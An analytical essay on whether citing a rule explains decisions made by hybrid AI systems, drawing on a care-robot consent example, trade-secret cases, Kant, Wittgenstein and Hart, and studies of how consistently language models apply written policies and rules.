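The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel distinguished judgements that characterise from judgements that appraise. A veterinarian can examine an animal's red blood cells and determine that it is anaemic without judging whether anaemia is bad. An engineer could treat harm in the same way. A hospital would fix a default and a utility scale in advance, and the learned component would estimate whether the patient had ended up below that default. Kim and colleagues need something like this when they claim that learning makes none of the normative judgements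 in their system, because the claim holds only if the propositions they give the learned component are matters of fact.

Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, thinks that much of social science relies on what she calls mixed hypotheses. These make an empirical claim about causes or statistics but define at least one variable in a way that presupposes a value judgement. "Unemployment lowers well-being" is mixed, because any measure of well-being depends on a view of what makes a life go well. "The robot harms 2% of the patients it washes" is also mixed. Alexandrova recommends that scientists keep making such claims but state the value judgements openly, check whether anyone disputes them, and consult the people whom the research affects.

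Her proposal and Nagel's both involve writing the value judgement down, but they differ on whether this must be done once or repeatedly. Once may be nearly enough for civilian status. Membership of an army is a fact. The dispute over the bomb-maker is partly about how to balance military need against the safety of civilians, but a government can settle it for its own forces by adopting one definition of direct participation. Harm is harder, because the right default differs between a gift, a purchase and a tip, and designers cannot list every such relationship in advance.

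Voluntariness may be the hardest to separate. Two nurses can know exactly what the woman's daughter said, how often she visits and how much the visits mean to her mother, and still disagree about whether the threat invalidated the mother's consent or was just ordinary family pressure. No further fact about the daughter would settle the disagreement.

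## The argument that citing the rule explains little

Suppose the care robot goes on washing the woman after her arm stiffens, and her son complains. The care home replies that the robot may touch a patient only if she consents, and that it followed this rule because it had recorded "consent: yes". The son accepts the rule but wants to know why a rigid arm and silence counted as consent, and the care home mentions neither.

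Put in general terms, his complaint is an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. To explain a decision to the person it affects is to say why she got this outcome and not the other one.
2. With the rule fixed, outcomes differ between cases only through classification.
3. Disputed cases are mostly disputes over classification.
4. The learned component gives no reason for its classification that the person can test.
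5. So the cited rule leaves the disputed part of the decision unexplained.

Premise 1 reflects what people usually want when they ask "why?". Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, takes the point from Tim Miller's survey of research on explanation. Miller says that good explanations are contrastive, so someone who explains a classification well also says why the alternatives are wrong. He adds that probabilities rarely explain much, because a statistical generalisation does not explain why this particular case is typical. So it would not help the son to hear that the learned component put the chance of his mother's unwillingness at 0.25.

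Courts have a related duty to explain their decisions. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on AI systems that retrieve legal texts, notes that Brazil's constitution makes a judicial decision void if the judge gives no reasons.

But what counts as an answer depends on which other outcome the person asking has in mind. If the woman had moved from a home whose robots never let go and asked why this one does, the rule would be a complete answer. Premise 1 supports the argument only when she compares her case with others under the same rule, or with another way her own case could have been classified.

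### A thousand washes

In an invented example, two care homes have robots with the same rule layer but different learned components, A and B. Both components label recordings of the same 1,000 washes, and each labels 300 of them "consent: no". They agree on 225 of these, but each has 75 that the other labels "consent: yes", so their labels differ on 150 washes. Because "no" always means "stop" and "yes" always means "may continue", the same rule gives opposite verdicts on those 150 washes.

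Both homes can truthfully cite that rule for all 1,000 decisions. Each robot stopped 300 washes and finished 700, but 150 patients would have got the opposite treatment in the other home. An inspector who compared only the totals would miss these differences and might conclude that the two homes treat patients alike. The rule cannot account for any of the differences, because it is the same in both homes. Similarly, a house cannot burn without oxygen, but oxygen does not explain why one house in a street burned down and the others did not.

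Adding rules can reduce the number of opposite verdicts. Suppose that in 20 of the 150 washes the robot is holding the patient upright, and the rule against letting a patient fall outranks the rule about consent. Both robots then hold on whatever their consent labels, which leaves 130 opposite verdicts. But the number can never rise above 150, because the rule layer receives only the labels. Premise 2 holds for any system in which the same labels always give the same verdict. It would fail only if the rule layer chose at random between verdicts, or if someone edited the rules between patients.

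### Grommets and load cells

Researchers in AI and law make their own version of the argument using real cases. They describe a lawsuit by its factors, which are typical patterns of facts that favor one side. CATO, a 1990s teaching program for American trade-secret law, has 26 factors, 13 for each side. For example, a plaintiff claiming a trade secret has a stronger case if it took security measures and a weaker one if competitors already knew the information.

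Programs that predict verdicts with machine learning cannot explain those verdicts in terms a lawyer would accept, so several researchers proposed explaining them with factors. In a case about the recipe for Lynchburg Lemonade, a CATO-style explanation is that the plaintiff disclosed the recipe in negotiations, but the distillery knew it was confidential, and such knowledge outweighed disclosure in an earlier case.

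Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2021), in *Explaining Factor Ascription*, accept that this works for the lemonade but argue that it fails elsewhere. Someone has to decide which factors are present before balancing them, and the explanation covers only the balancing. This first step, which they call "factor ascription", is case classification. They show the gap with two cases, one about an absent factor and one about a present factor.

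Arco Industries made grommets, flexible seals that fit around a cable where it passes through a car panel. Its engineer Phillip Rubright patented an improved grommet for the company, then left and helped found Chemcast, which began to sell a rival one. Arco sued. Mumford and colleagues find three factors in the case, all favoring Chemcast: Arco had disclosed the information to outsiders, competitors knew it, and anyone could work it out from the product. Under a factor-based explanation, Chemcast would win because there was no trade secret.

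They argue that this would not have satisfied Arco. Arco thought that it had a unique product, protected by a patent, and that Chemcast's was identical. These would be two factors in Arco's favour, and Arco needed to hear why they did not apply.

In *Arco Industries Corporation v. Chemcast Corporation* (1980), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave reasons that a reader can check against documents. Arco's patent covered only grommets with a "recess", a word the patent claim did not define. Arco said that Chemcast's grommet had one because its flat surface lay lower than the ridge around its edge. The judges turned to the patent's detailed description, in which the recess is a further indentation below the flat surface. They also noted that the patent examiner had refused a version with the ridge and accepted one with the recess, so the recess had to be more than the drop from the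 ridge.

(Mumford and colleagues simplify the case. The recess settled only the patent claim. Arco's separate trade-secret claim concerned its production methods, and it failed because those methods were well known in the trade and the company had routinely shown suppliers and customers around the plant. Arco's former president said he had regarded the factory layout as secret, but the judges held that a private intention on which the company never acted was not enough. That is also an explanation of why a factor was absent.)

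In the other case, the A. H. Emery Company, which made hydraulic load cells for weighing heavy loads, dismissed Hugh Mills, a salesman who had once been an engineer there. Mills set out to build a rival cell with new partners. He paid $150 for a set of drawings from Robert Northrop, a former Emery draftsman who had drawn the parts from memory. In *AH Emery Company v. Marcan Products Corporation* (1967), the trial court, the Southern District of New York, found no express contract between the parties. Mumford and colleagues report that the defendants denied breaching any confidence because they had signed no confidentiality agreement.

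The defendants lost anyway. Mumford and colleagues explain that the factor "knew the information was confidential" applied because the defendants had learned the information through their jobs at Emery, knew it was confidential, and owed their employer a duty of fidelity at the time. The Second Circuit upheld the decision in *AH Emery Company v. Marcan Products Corporation* (1968). It agreed that Emery had given up any secret in the features a buyer could see or measure, but not in the tolerances, the amounts by which a part can vary and still work, because nobody can determine those from a finished part. Mills would have learned none of this from being told only that the factor was present.

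Mumford and colleagues propose that a person should be able to ask a system "why?" about any factor in its explanation, and "why not?" about any factor it leaves out. Asking "why not?" is easier with a catalogue such as CATO's, because the losing party can check its 26 named factors for missing ones. The care robot's rule has a single term, "consent", with no named parts, so the son must think of the considerations himself.

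They also explain that so little work existed on the subject because most researchers since the 1980s had taken the factors in a case as given. The practice continues. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), which tests language models on legal reasoning, defines a case as a set of factors and an outcome. *XAI-LAW* (2026) describes a tool that prints a tree of reasons for a verdict. In one example, the verdict is that Carlo is guilty of injuring Beatrice, and the program includes as a given fact that a skin lesion is a physical illness. If Carlo's lawyer disputed that fact, the tree would contain no reasons for it.

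Some classifications are easy to explain because they lie on a scale. If an earlier court held that 15 months abroad is a long stay, then 17 months is a long stay too, and the earlier case is the reason. Bench-Capon extends this to two scales at once, in deciding whether someone has moved their tax residence. Suppose courts have found a move after 36 months abroad with 60% of income earned there, and after 60 months with 20%, but no move after 48 months with 20%. He draws a line through the two cases in which the person had moved. With m for months abroad and p for the percentage earned there, it is

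p = 120 − 5m/3

and the factor "enough income given the absence" applies on or above it. At 48 months the line is at 40%, so someone with 30% falls short and can see by how much. She can also object, because other lines and curves fit the three precedents equally well, and some of them put her on the winning side. But there is no such scale for whether a dip in a grommet is a recess, as Mumford and colleagues acknowledge, and they suggest that cases like this may need analogy or some model of common sense.

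### What the son did learn

Someone defending the care home could answer that its reply was more useful than the son thought. Because the rule is public, his mother knew before the wash that her willingness mattered, and a patient who can speak can act on that by saying "stop". From the reply, the son also learned that his complaint has to show that she did not consent, and that he does not need to argue about whether the wash was good for her. A purely learned system that went straight from video to "continue" would have provided neither advantage.

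A rule excludes a consideration only if the classification beneath it does too. No rule in the rule layer concerns staffing or schedules, but the robot could still have carried on because the morning round was running late. Suppose the training labels came from nurses who, when short of time, tended to record consent when it was in doubt. If the learned component receives the time of day as an input, it may have learned the same habit, and the late round would then affect the verdict through the label.

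Citing the rule still provides the first two benefits, so "explains little" is too strong. The son now knows which word his mother's treatment depended on, but not why that word applied to her.

### What people dispute

Premise 3, that most disputed cases are disputes over classification, is the weakest of the four. Its only support is a set of examples, and not all of them fit.

In Arco, the appeal judges reversed the trial judge for an error of law. He had failed to apply the rule that a company cannot use a lawsuit to win back what it gave up to obtain its patent. They said his mistake was not in finding the two grommets substantially equivalent. Even the argument about the recess was largely about what the word meant in this patent, which is a question of interpretation. Once the judges had settled the meaning, the classification was easy.

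Much of the Emery trial concerned plain facts. The defendants said their machinist had based his drawings on measurements of an Emery cell and on what the others told him, and the judge had to decide whether he had copied Northrop's drawings instead.

In other cases, the dispute is about how to weigh the factors. Bench-Capon discusses Boeing's suit against Sierracin, a supplier that kept making cockpit windows for the spare-parts market after Boeing ended its contracts. In his analysis, there was no doubt about which factors were present. Boeing had shown its drawings to outsiders, but only under restrictions, and Sierracin had signed more than 270 contracts with a confidentiality clause. The question was which factor should prevail. His proposed explanation answers it by citing a precedent, so here citing the rule explains the disputed part well.

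People can also object to a rule itself. A family might think that a robot should not wash a patient with advanced dementia at all, even if she seems to agree. To challenge the rule, they only need to know exactly what it is, which the home tells them by citing it.

Three lawsuits can neither support nor refute a claim about what most disputes are about. But a different form of the premise does hold in a hybrid system, because the design merges disputes that a court would keep separate. By premise 2, anyone who accepts the rules and their ranking but rejects the verdict must be disputing a label, so no survey of disputes is needed. One relative might think the sensor missed the moment when the woman tried to pull away, another that consent requires a word or a nod, and a third that this stiffening was a refusal. These are disagreements over detection, interpretation and classification. If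 a single trained network produces the label "consent: yes" directly from the sensor data, all three relatives are disputing that label, and they cannot tell from its records which of their points the system got wrong.

Another objection is that most cases are easy. Bench-Capon notes that in HYPO, the program from which CATO descends, ten of the thirteen scales used to compare cases had only two values, so a factor such as bribery was either present or not. He also expects that where officials decide from an application form, as they do for many welfare benefits, someone could read the factors directly from the form. In such cases citing the rule can be a full explanation. If a scheme requires applicants to be at least 65 and refuses a man of 52, he can tell from the rule that he is too young. Miller's survey found that people prefer selective explanations of this kind.

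A factor with only two values can still be hard to ascribe. The parties in Arco disputed whether there was a recess, and those in Emery disputed whether there was knowledge of confidentiality. But the objection does limit how much the argument matters in practice. If relatives dispute one wash in a hundred, the rule may be explanation enough for the other ninety-nine. It may even be enough when the robot makes a gross error. If a patient shouts "stop" and the record reads "consent: yes", anyone who was in the room can see what went wrong.

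### Evidence in place of reasons

Kim and colleagues would question whether the son is owed a reason at all. In their design, ethical principles generate a proposition, and learning only establishes whether it is true. One of their examples is a man who plans to steal a watch from an open display because he wants one and can get away with it. Under the generalisation principle, his plan is ethical only if he could still get away with it when everyone with the same reasons stole too. He couldn't, because shops would tighten their security, and Kim and colleagues suggest checking this by asking shop owners how they would react. Someone who doubts the answer can ask more shop owners and does not need a philosophical argument.

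If "consent: yes" is a factual finding in the same way, the son is like a patient who doubts a blood test. He should ask how often the test is wrong and have someone repeat it.

This is a good answer where the designers have fixed what a term means. Kim and colleagues partly do this for consent by treating informed consent as equivalent to including the possibility of interference in one's own plans. If the care home adopted that definition, whether the woman's plans for the morning included a wash by a robot would be a fact about her. But her plans might include a wash without settling whether the robot may keep gripping an arm that has gone stiff. Asking her beforehand would help only if someone had thought to ask about that.

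A second difficulty is that their propositions concern what an agent "can rationally believe". Braking for the pedestrian passed their test because the driver can rationally believe it possible to avoid a rear-end collision, even if that is improbable. Data can show how improbable avoiding the collision is, but not at what point believing it possible stops being rational.

Even where a label is plainly factual, the reply does not fully answer the argument. People can challenge the survey of shop owners because everyone knows how it was done. If a component returned "false" without any evidence, the would-be thief would have nothing to check. Premise 4 should therefore require a reason or evidence that the person can test, which a bare label does not provide.

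### Judges are opaque too

Perhaps the son is asking for more than he would get from a nurse. If she had continued the wash and he had asked why, she might have said "I could tell she was all right", and most people would have asked nothing more. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human deciders are.

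Zerilli and colleagues point out that people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. A sentencing judge can say how much weight each consideration received, but not how their brain arrived at those weights. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was honest. They also cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people trying to push into a queue for a photocopier succeeded more often if they added "because I have to make copies", although everyone in the queue had to make copies. That finding should worry the care home too, since its reply to the son may satisfy many relatives for the same reason.

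Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object to opaque algorithms more than to opaque judges and doctors because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions (reported in Young, 2022). This may explain why the son finds the robot's silence more irritating than the nurse's, but it does not make either answer adequate.

Zerilli and colleagues still support a right to explanation, but they want explanations to resemble the reasons people give one another, not descriptions of a system's internal workings. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this level of description the intentional stance. For example, we explain why Mary stayed at home on Saturday by saying that she is saving for a house, without mentioning her neurons. One kind of explanation they recommend states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. A driver might learn, for instance, that she would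 have qualified for the cheapest insurance if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

The best reply to their comparison comes from the Emery trial. Judge McLean wrote that he had watched the witnesses and taken their demeanour into account. Nobody could check that, and the appeal court accepted his view of who was honest. On this point he was as opaque as Zerilli and colleagues would predict. On the question he called the crux of the case, whether the machinist had copied Northrop's drawings, he gave reasons of another kind:

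- Northrop's memory had failed him on some dimensions. Where his drawings differed from the real Emery part, the machinist's drawings agreed with Northrop's and not with the part he said he had measured.
- Both sets of drawings named a grade of steel that nobody can identify by looking at it.
- Both also specified "Ryerson 5-317" steel. The Ryerson company made no such steel, and the designation was Northrop's mistake.

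The defendants could have challenged any of these by comparing the drawings or by asking Ryerson, even if the judge had first decided against them because he disliked their faces. Mumford and colleagues similarly say that a legal explanation need not describe how the judge actually reached the decision, but must show why the decision applies the law properly and be able to survive an appeal.

Premise 4 therefore should not be about opacity, because a person can test a reason without access to the mind or network that produced the decision, as long as the reason can be checked on its own. If a nurse says only "I could tell", citing the rule on consent explains her decision as little as it explains the robot's.

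Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, defends a higher standard for machines on other grounds. He grants that AI may be as transparent as people are, but argues that its opacity is more dangerous. Human thought is hidden, but it evolved slowly and works in much the same way in everyone. AI systems change fast, learn from very different data and pursue different goals, so their hidden workings vary more. Some of his examples are extreme, such as a system that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would choose to do. In a more familiar example, he expects people to go on being racist in predictable ways, while AI may find new ways to be racist and new ways to hide it.

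Hill's point has some force for case classification. Relatives know roughly how nurses go wrong, for example that a tired nurse hurries or that a new one may not recognise a particular patient's habits. They don't have this knowledge of a learned component, which might infer consent from the pattern on a sleeve. But Hill overstates how uniform people are, since experienced nurses can disagree about what the same rigid arm means. A care home that installs one component for all its patients may get more consistent labels than it got from its staff. Zerilli and colleagues would add that the standard should depend on the stakes and not on who decides, and in the bathroom the stakes are the same for nurse and robot. Hill's argument supports checking a learned component more thoroughly before anyone relies on it, but it does not show that a testable reason from a machine is worth less than the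 same reason from a judge.

### Reasons from a learned component

It is still unclear whether a learned component can supply such reasons, but Mumford and colleagues were fairly hopeful in 2021. They thought machine learning might explain the step from facts to a single factor more satisfactorily than the step from facts to a verdict, because the latter is much longer and passes through factors and legal issues. They said this would have to be tested by experiment. They planned a hybrid system in which a language model ascribes the factors and a rule layer written by experts derives the decision. The model's attention weights, numbers that reflect how heavily it draws on each sentence, would show which facts lay behind a factor.

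Highlighted sentences would help a party who suspected that the model had overlooked something, but they would not have answered Arco. A model could highlight the description of the grommet's surface without indicating why a drop below the ridge is not a recess.

In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) had a language model write several thousand short passages, each expressing one of CATO's 26 factors or none. They checked the labels with two other models and had people read a sample. Then they trained simple classifiers to detect whether a factor was present in a passage from the internal activations of three open models. For every factor in every model, the classifiers ranked passages with the factor above passages without it almost perfectly.

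A classifier that saw only the words and pairs of words in each passage did so too. Zhang and Ashley accept that their result therefore does not separate information about the factor from the wording that expresses it. A model might associate a passage with reverse engineering because it encodes that someone could recover the information by inspecting the product, because the phrasing is familiar, or because the setting is commercial. The difference matters in law. CATO has separate factors for information that someone could reverse-engineer and information that the defendant did reverse-engineer, and the first may apply to a case without the second.

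They also found that five selected internal features do nearly as well as the full set of activations. A single feature does somewhat worse, but still well, and they list the position of the best one for each factor. In one model, the feature for "could be reverse-engineered" is number 790 in layer 9. This helps with inspection, because an expert could feed that model new passages and check whether the feature responds to those that meet the legal definition. But telling a losing party that "feature 790 was active" is hardly a better answer than giving them a probability of 0.25.

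Premise 4 is true of systems that record only a label, and of many that add a score or a highlighted passage, but it does not follow merely from a component having learned its behaviour. A designer can attach reasons that a person can test. For example, the son might learn that the robot would have recorded "consent: no" if his mother had pulled her arm back by five centimetres. He could reply that she has not been able to move it that far since her stroke.

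The weaker premises support a narrower conclusion. Citing the rule leaves the disputed part of a decision unexplained when a person accepts the rules and their ranking but disputes the label, and the system gives her no reason or evidence for the label that she can test. The five centimetres would give the son something to dispute if the robot's label really depends on them. If someone added that reason afterwards to make the record look complete, the son would be arguing against a standard the robot never applied.

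## Whether more detailed rules can remove the judgment

The care home could try to prevent complaints like the son's by defining its terms more closely. Suppose its ethics board adds a sentence to the rulebook: "A patient who resists the touch with her body does not consent to it." The son would then ask whether his mother's stiffening was resistance. That question is narrower than whether she consented, but answering it still requires someone to classify a rigid arm. The board could define resistance too, but people would then disagree about some word in the new definition.

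### Kant's regress

Kant described this problem in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A132–134/B171–174). He distinguished the understanding, which supplies rules, from judgement, which decides whether something falls under a given rule. General logic cannot teach judgement, he argued, because it could do so only with more rules, and using those would take judgement as well. In steps:

1. To apply a rule to a case, someone must decide whether the case falls under the rule's terms.
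2. A second rule can guide that decision, but someone must then decide whether the case falls under the second rule's terms.
3. The same is true of a third rule, and of every rule after it.
4. People do manage to apply rules, so at some point someone classifies a case without consulting another rule.

The chain of premises Robert Alexy would write out for the woman at the basin stops in the same way. Its last factual premise is that she went rigid when touched, and no premise defines "rigid".

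Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but cannot learn from instruction. A doctor may know many excellent rules and still misapply them, because he lacks either natural judgement or practice on real cases. Kant thought the great benefit of examples was that they sharpen judgement. Designers of hybrid systems make a similar division, giving rules to the rule layer and examples to the learned component.

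Examples can also be misunderstood, as Ludwig Wittgenstein illustrated in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher trains a pupil to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and tests him on numbers up to 1000. Past 1000 the pupil writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and when the teacher objects, he answers that he went on in the same way. Everything he had seen fits both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000, then add 4". The teacher can explain further, but the pupil can misunderstand the explanation too. Wittgenstein inferred that following a rule cannot always mean interpreting it first, because any action would fit the rule under some interpretation. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, reads him as holding that a community's continuing practice fixes what a rule means in a new case.

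A learned component is in the same position as the pupil, because many different functions fit any finite set of training examples. The two care homes' components gave opposite labels to 150 of 1,000 washes, yet both could have matched every label in their training data.

### No vehicles in the park

In "Verifiability" (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann explained why definitions of ordinary words have gaps. If a creature that looks and purrs like a cat grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, the meaning of "cat" would not determine whether it was still one. Nobody had a reason to settle such cases beforehand. Waismann called this open texture and distinguished it from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people use it inconsistently, which a more exact rule can fix. More exact rules cannot remove open texture, because nobody can list in advance everything that might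 turn up.

Hart brought the idea into law. His 1958 example is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, so it falls in the core of settled meaning. Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars fall in what he called the penumbra, where the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied that even the core depends on the rule's purpose. He asked whether the rule would forbid local patriots from mounting a working army truck on a pedestal as a war memorial.

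Looking up a rule's words in a dictionary does not help much. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, note that a Webster's dictionary defines a vehicle as a means of carrying or transporting something, which includes baby strollers. They also describe a 2022 ruling in which a federal judge in Florida struck down the mask mandate on public transport. The case depended on the meaning of "sanitation", for which the judge found two dictionary senses, cleaning and keeping things clean. The dictionary had no rule for choosing between them. She chose the first, but only the second would have covered masks.

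Lawyers use general maxims, called canons of interpretation, to decide how to read a rule. Hart wrote in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that the canons can reduce uncertainty about how a rule applies but cannot eliminate it, because they are general rules too and their words need interpreting.

### What the arguments leave standing

Kant, Waismann and Hart give good reason to think that no definition settles every possible case, but definitions still help, as Hart concedes in his remark about the canons. The regress has to stop somewhere, and a good definition stops it at words people agree about. If the two nurses who disagree about "consents" would always agree about "pulled her arm away", then a rule about pulling away ends many of their disputes.

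More specific wording settled the insurance dispute in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024). James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, installed an in-ground trampoline in a customer's garden, and a girl later hurt herself on it. When the family sued, Snell turned to his insurer, United Specialty, whose policy covered claims arising from his "landscaping". Nobody disputed what he had done, but it was unclear whether it counted as landscaping, since digging out and levelling a garden is typical landscaping and putting up play equipment is not. The federal appeals court did not need to decide this. Snell had stated in his insurance application that his work did not include installing recreational or playground equipment, and under Alabama law the application was part of the policy. A trampoline is clearly recreational equipment, so Snell lost.

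If a rule mentions only measurements, a program can apply it without judgement, but people still need judgement to choose the thresholds. Suppose the care robot must let go if the patient's arm pushes back with more than 20 newtons for two seconds. That threshold will fit some patients badly. A woman whose Parkinson's disease keeps her arms rigid would never get washed, and a very frail woman could never refuse. The board could add an exception for each, but then someone has to decide who is "very frail".

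Hart thought that people should not even want a rule so detailed that it settles every case in advance, because its writers would be deciding cases they could not foresee. A more detailed rule leaves fewer cases in dispute, but it gives definite, wrong answers in some cases that a vaguer rule would have left open. To measure how much added detail reduces the number of disputed cases, researchers have begun having language models apply the rules.

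### Classifiers that read the policy

The usual way to build a classifier for harmful content is to have people label thousands of examples under a written policy and train a model on the labels. The model never receives the policy. It has to infer the policy from the differences between examples with different labels, and it must be retrained if the policy changes. In the earlier formula's notation, such a classifier computes C(x), and the policy affects C only through the training labels.

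In October 2025, OpenAI released two models that work differently, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes a policy p and a piece of content x together, writes out a chain of reasoning, and gives a label, C(x, p). For example, a games forum could supply a policy on posts about cheating, and a shopping site could supply one on fake reviews. Either could change its definitions without retraining the model.

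Even this approach, which looks ideal for applying detailed rules, depends heavily on training. OpenAI developed it in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding the model when its labels matched the judgements of human experts. The model therefore learned from examples of expert classification, much as Kant thought people sharpen their judgement through examples.

In the main internal test in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), each model received several policies at once and scored a point for a text only if its labels under all of them matched the reference labels.

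| Model | All labels correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% |

These scores are less bad than they look, because the test is strict. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, but if there were five and a model labelled a text correctly under each one 86% of the time, independently, it would get all five right only 47% of the time. The gap between the second and last rows matters more. Both models received the same policies, but the larger safeguard model is the older one after further training, which raised the score by almost 14 percentage points. The words of the policies alone had not been enough to produce the experts' labels.

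OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform a model that reasons directly from the policy, especially on complex risks. It also says that reasoning is slow and takes a lot of computing power, so it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content worth examining. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. OpenAI also warns that the written reasoning may misstate the policy, which matters for anyone hoping to use it in an audit.

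### Rewriting the rules until judges agree

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested the two remedies lawyers use for unclear statutes, which are telling judges how to interpret them and rewriting them. They took 56 rules, such as "minimize overall threats to humanity", from an early version of the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Five open models from three developers judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, the five models disagreed on more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one that a reply must show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, they disagreed on over 85%.

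They measured disagreement by entropy. If P(y) is the share of judges who give verdict y in conversation s, then

D(s) = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

The entropy of the judges' verdicts is 0 when they all agree and highest when they split evenly. With logarithms to base 2 and two possible verdicts, one dissenter among twelve judges gives about 0.41, and an even split gives 1.

For the first remedy, He and colleagues added an instruction on how to read the rule, such as narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. They tried twelve instructions on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules with the most disagreement. Judges with no instruction disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on every rule. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement on a rule against making assumptions about the user, but few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit.

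He et al. also argue that narrowing the set of permitted interpretations can only reduce entropy or leave it unchanged. That is true if a single interpretation remains and every judge follows it correctly, but not in general. If eleven of twelve interpretations give "complies" and one gives "violates", entropy is 0.41. If the authorities then permit only two interpretations, one giving each verdict, entropy rises to 1.

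The second remedy had a larger effect. One model judged each conversation twelve times, once under each instruction, and a smaller model proposed new wordings for the five rules on which the twelve verdicts differed most. In one version, the smaller model wrote ten candidates per round and kept the one with the lowest entropy. In another, He and colleagues trained it with a reward for agreement and a penalty for changing too much of the text. The table shows the average entropy for the best rewordings on 5,000 conversations that were not used in the rewriting.

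| Subject of the rule | Original wording | New wording | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | discourage and oppose | not promote or condone | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family, property | respect | not infringe upon | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | respect | not contain content that violates | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | minimize overall threats | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
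| Long-term risks | minimize | prioritize actions that reduce | 0.337 | 0.016 |

(One passage of the paper describes the change to the torture rule the other way round, but the lists of rules agree with the table.)

Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most of them saw no substantial shift in meaning for these five, but the first three rows suggest there was one. Under the old wording, a judge who reads the rule strictly will say that a chatbot's bread recipe does not "discourage and oppose" torture, while one who reads it by its purpose will say that this doesn't matter. Under the new wording, the recipe complies because it doesn't promote torture. The judges now agree because the rule has changed from a duty to speak against torture to a ban on speaking for it, which nearly every ordinary conversation satisfies.

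That may well be what Anthropic wanted. But we can't tell from agreement alone, because a rule that every reply must contain at least one word would also have an entropy of 0. He and colleagues accept that their method does not guarantee a rule still matches its author's intent. The near-zero figures also come from one model under twelve instructions, so they do not show that five different models would agree about the new rules.

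### One trampoline, nine questions

Judge Kevin Newsom, who sat on the Snell case, joined the court's decision but wrote separately about "landscaping". He had asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, and he suggested that judges consider consulting language models because their training data contain so much everyday English. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a query by Judge Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia's highest court, who asked a model to classify a set of facts rather than interpret a word. In an animal-cruelty case, he asked whether shutting a dog in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat harms it.

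In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether models answer such questions consistently. They used 138 invented insurance disputes, each with a definition of what the policy covers and a story about a loss. In one, a policy covers car accessories "while in or on the car", and an accident damages a driver's satellite navigation unit. About 30 people had already judged each dispute.

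Purushothama and colleagues asked 15 models about each dispute in nine formats. Some formats asked whether the policyholder was covered, with the options ordered "yes or no" or "no or yes". Others asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered, whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or which of two lettered options was right. In 2,061 of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute, at least one verdict conflicted with the others. A lawyer could rephrase the question until the model gave the answer that suited the client.

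The count overstates the problem somewhat. Each pair needed nine matching verdicts to pass, and some formats would confuse people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered. Without the four worst formats, the models were unanimous about a third of the time. The models were also weak by present standards. They included GPT-2, from 2019, and no reasoning models. The best result came from GPT-4 with the plain yes-or-no question, which predicted the majority view among the human participants 83% of the time. Always answering "covered" would have scored 61%.

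*Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) summarises follow-up experiments from Schneider's laboratory, which also took part in the insurance study. Newer leading commercial models did better. They were less sensitive to how the question was framed and agreed with people to some extent, but they still occasionally gave an implausible answer. Schneider and Anastasopoulos would let a judge ask a model for arguments on both sides, as long as the judge evaluates them, but would not let the model settle a hard case.

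### Adding conditions and exceptions

Rule writers mostly add detail through conditions, exceptions and negations, and these are where models have the most trouble. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, wrote 12 criteria for judging how well a counsellor handles a support conversation, for example that she asks about the client's situation before giving advice. Each criterion came in four forms:

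- a plain requirement
- a negative sentence with the same meaning as the plain one
- a requirement with a condition, such as "if the client has not asked for advice"
- a requirement followed by an exception, with the same meaning as the conditional one

Six inexpensive models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged Korean dialogues under every form of the rule, in Korean and in English. No human checked the verdicts, but if a model gives different verdicts under two rules that mean the same thing, one verdict must be wrong. The models contradicted themselves in this way in 11% to 15% of cases. The odds that two models disagreed were also 5.6 times higher for the negative, conditional and exception forms combined than for the plain form.

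One model correctly identified a summary of the conversation in a counsellor's last turn, but still classified her as having violated a Korean rule against finishing without one.

Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model that Han and Kim ran for comparison, was much steadier. On the constructed dialogues it changed its verdict in at most 3.5% of cases, and with English rules its verdict never changed between the plain and negative forms. It is unclear how much of this steadiness came from the model's size, because it also ran with reasoning switched on and about a tenth of its verdicts are missing. Errors like the backwards rule are mistakes about the logic of a sentence, and better models should make fewer of them.

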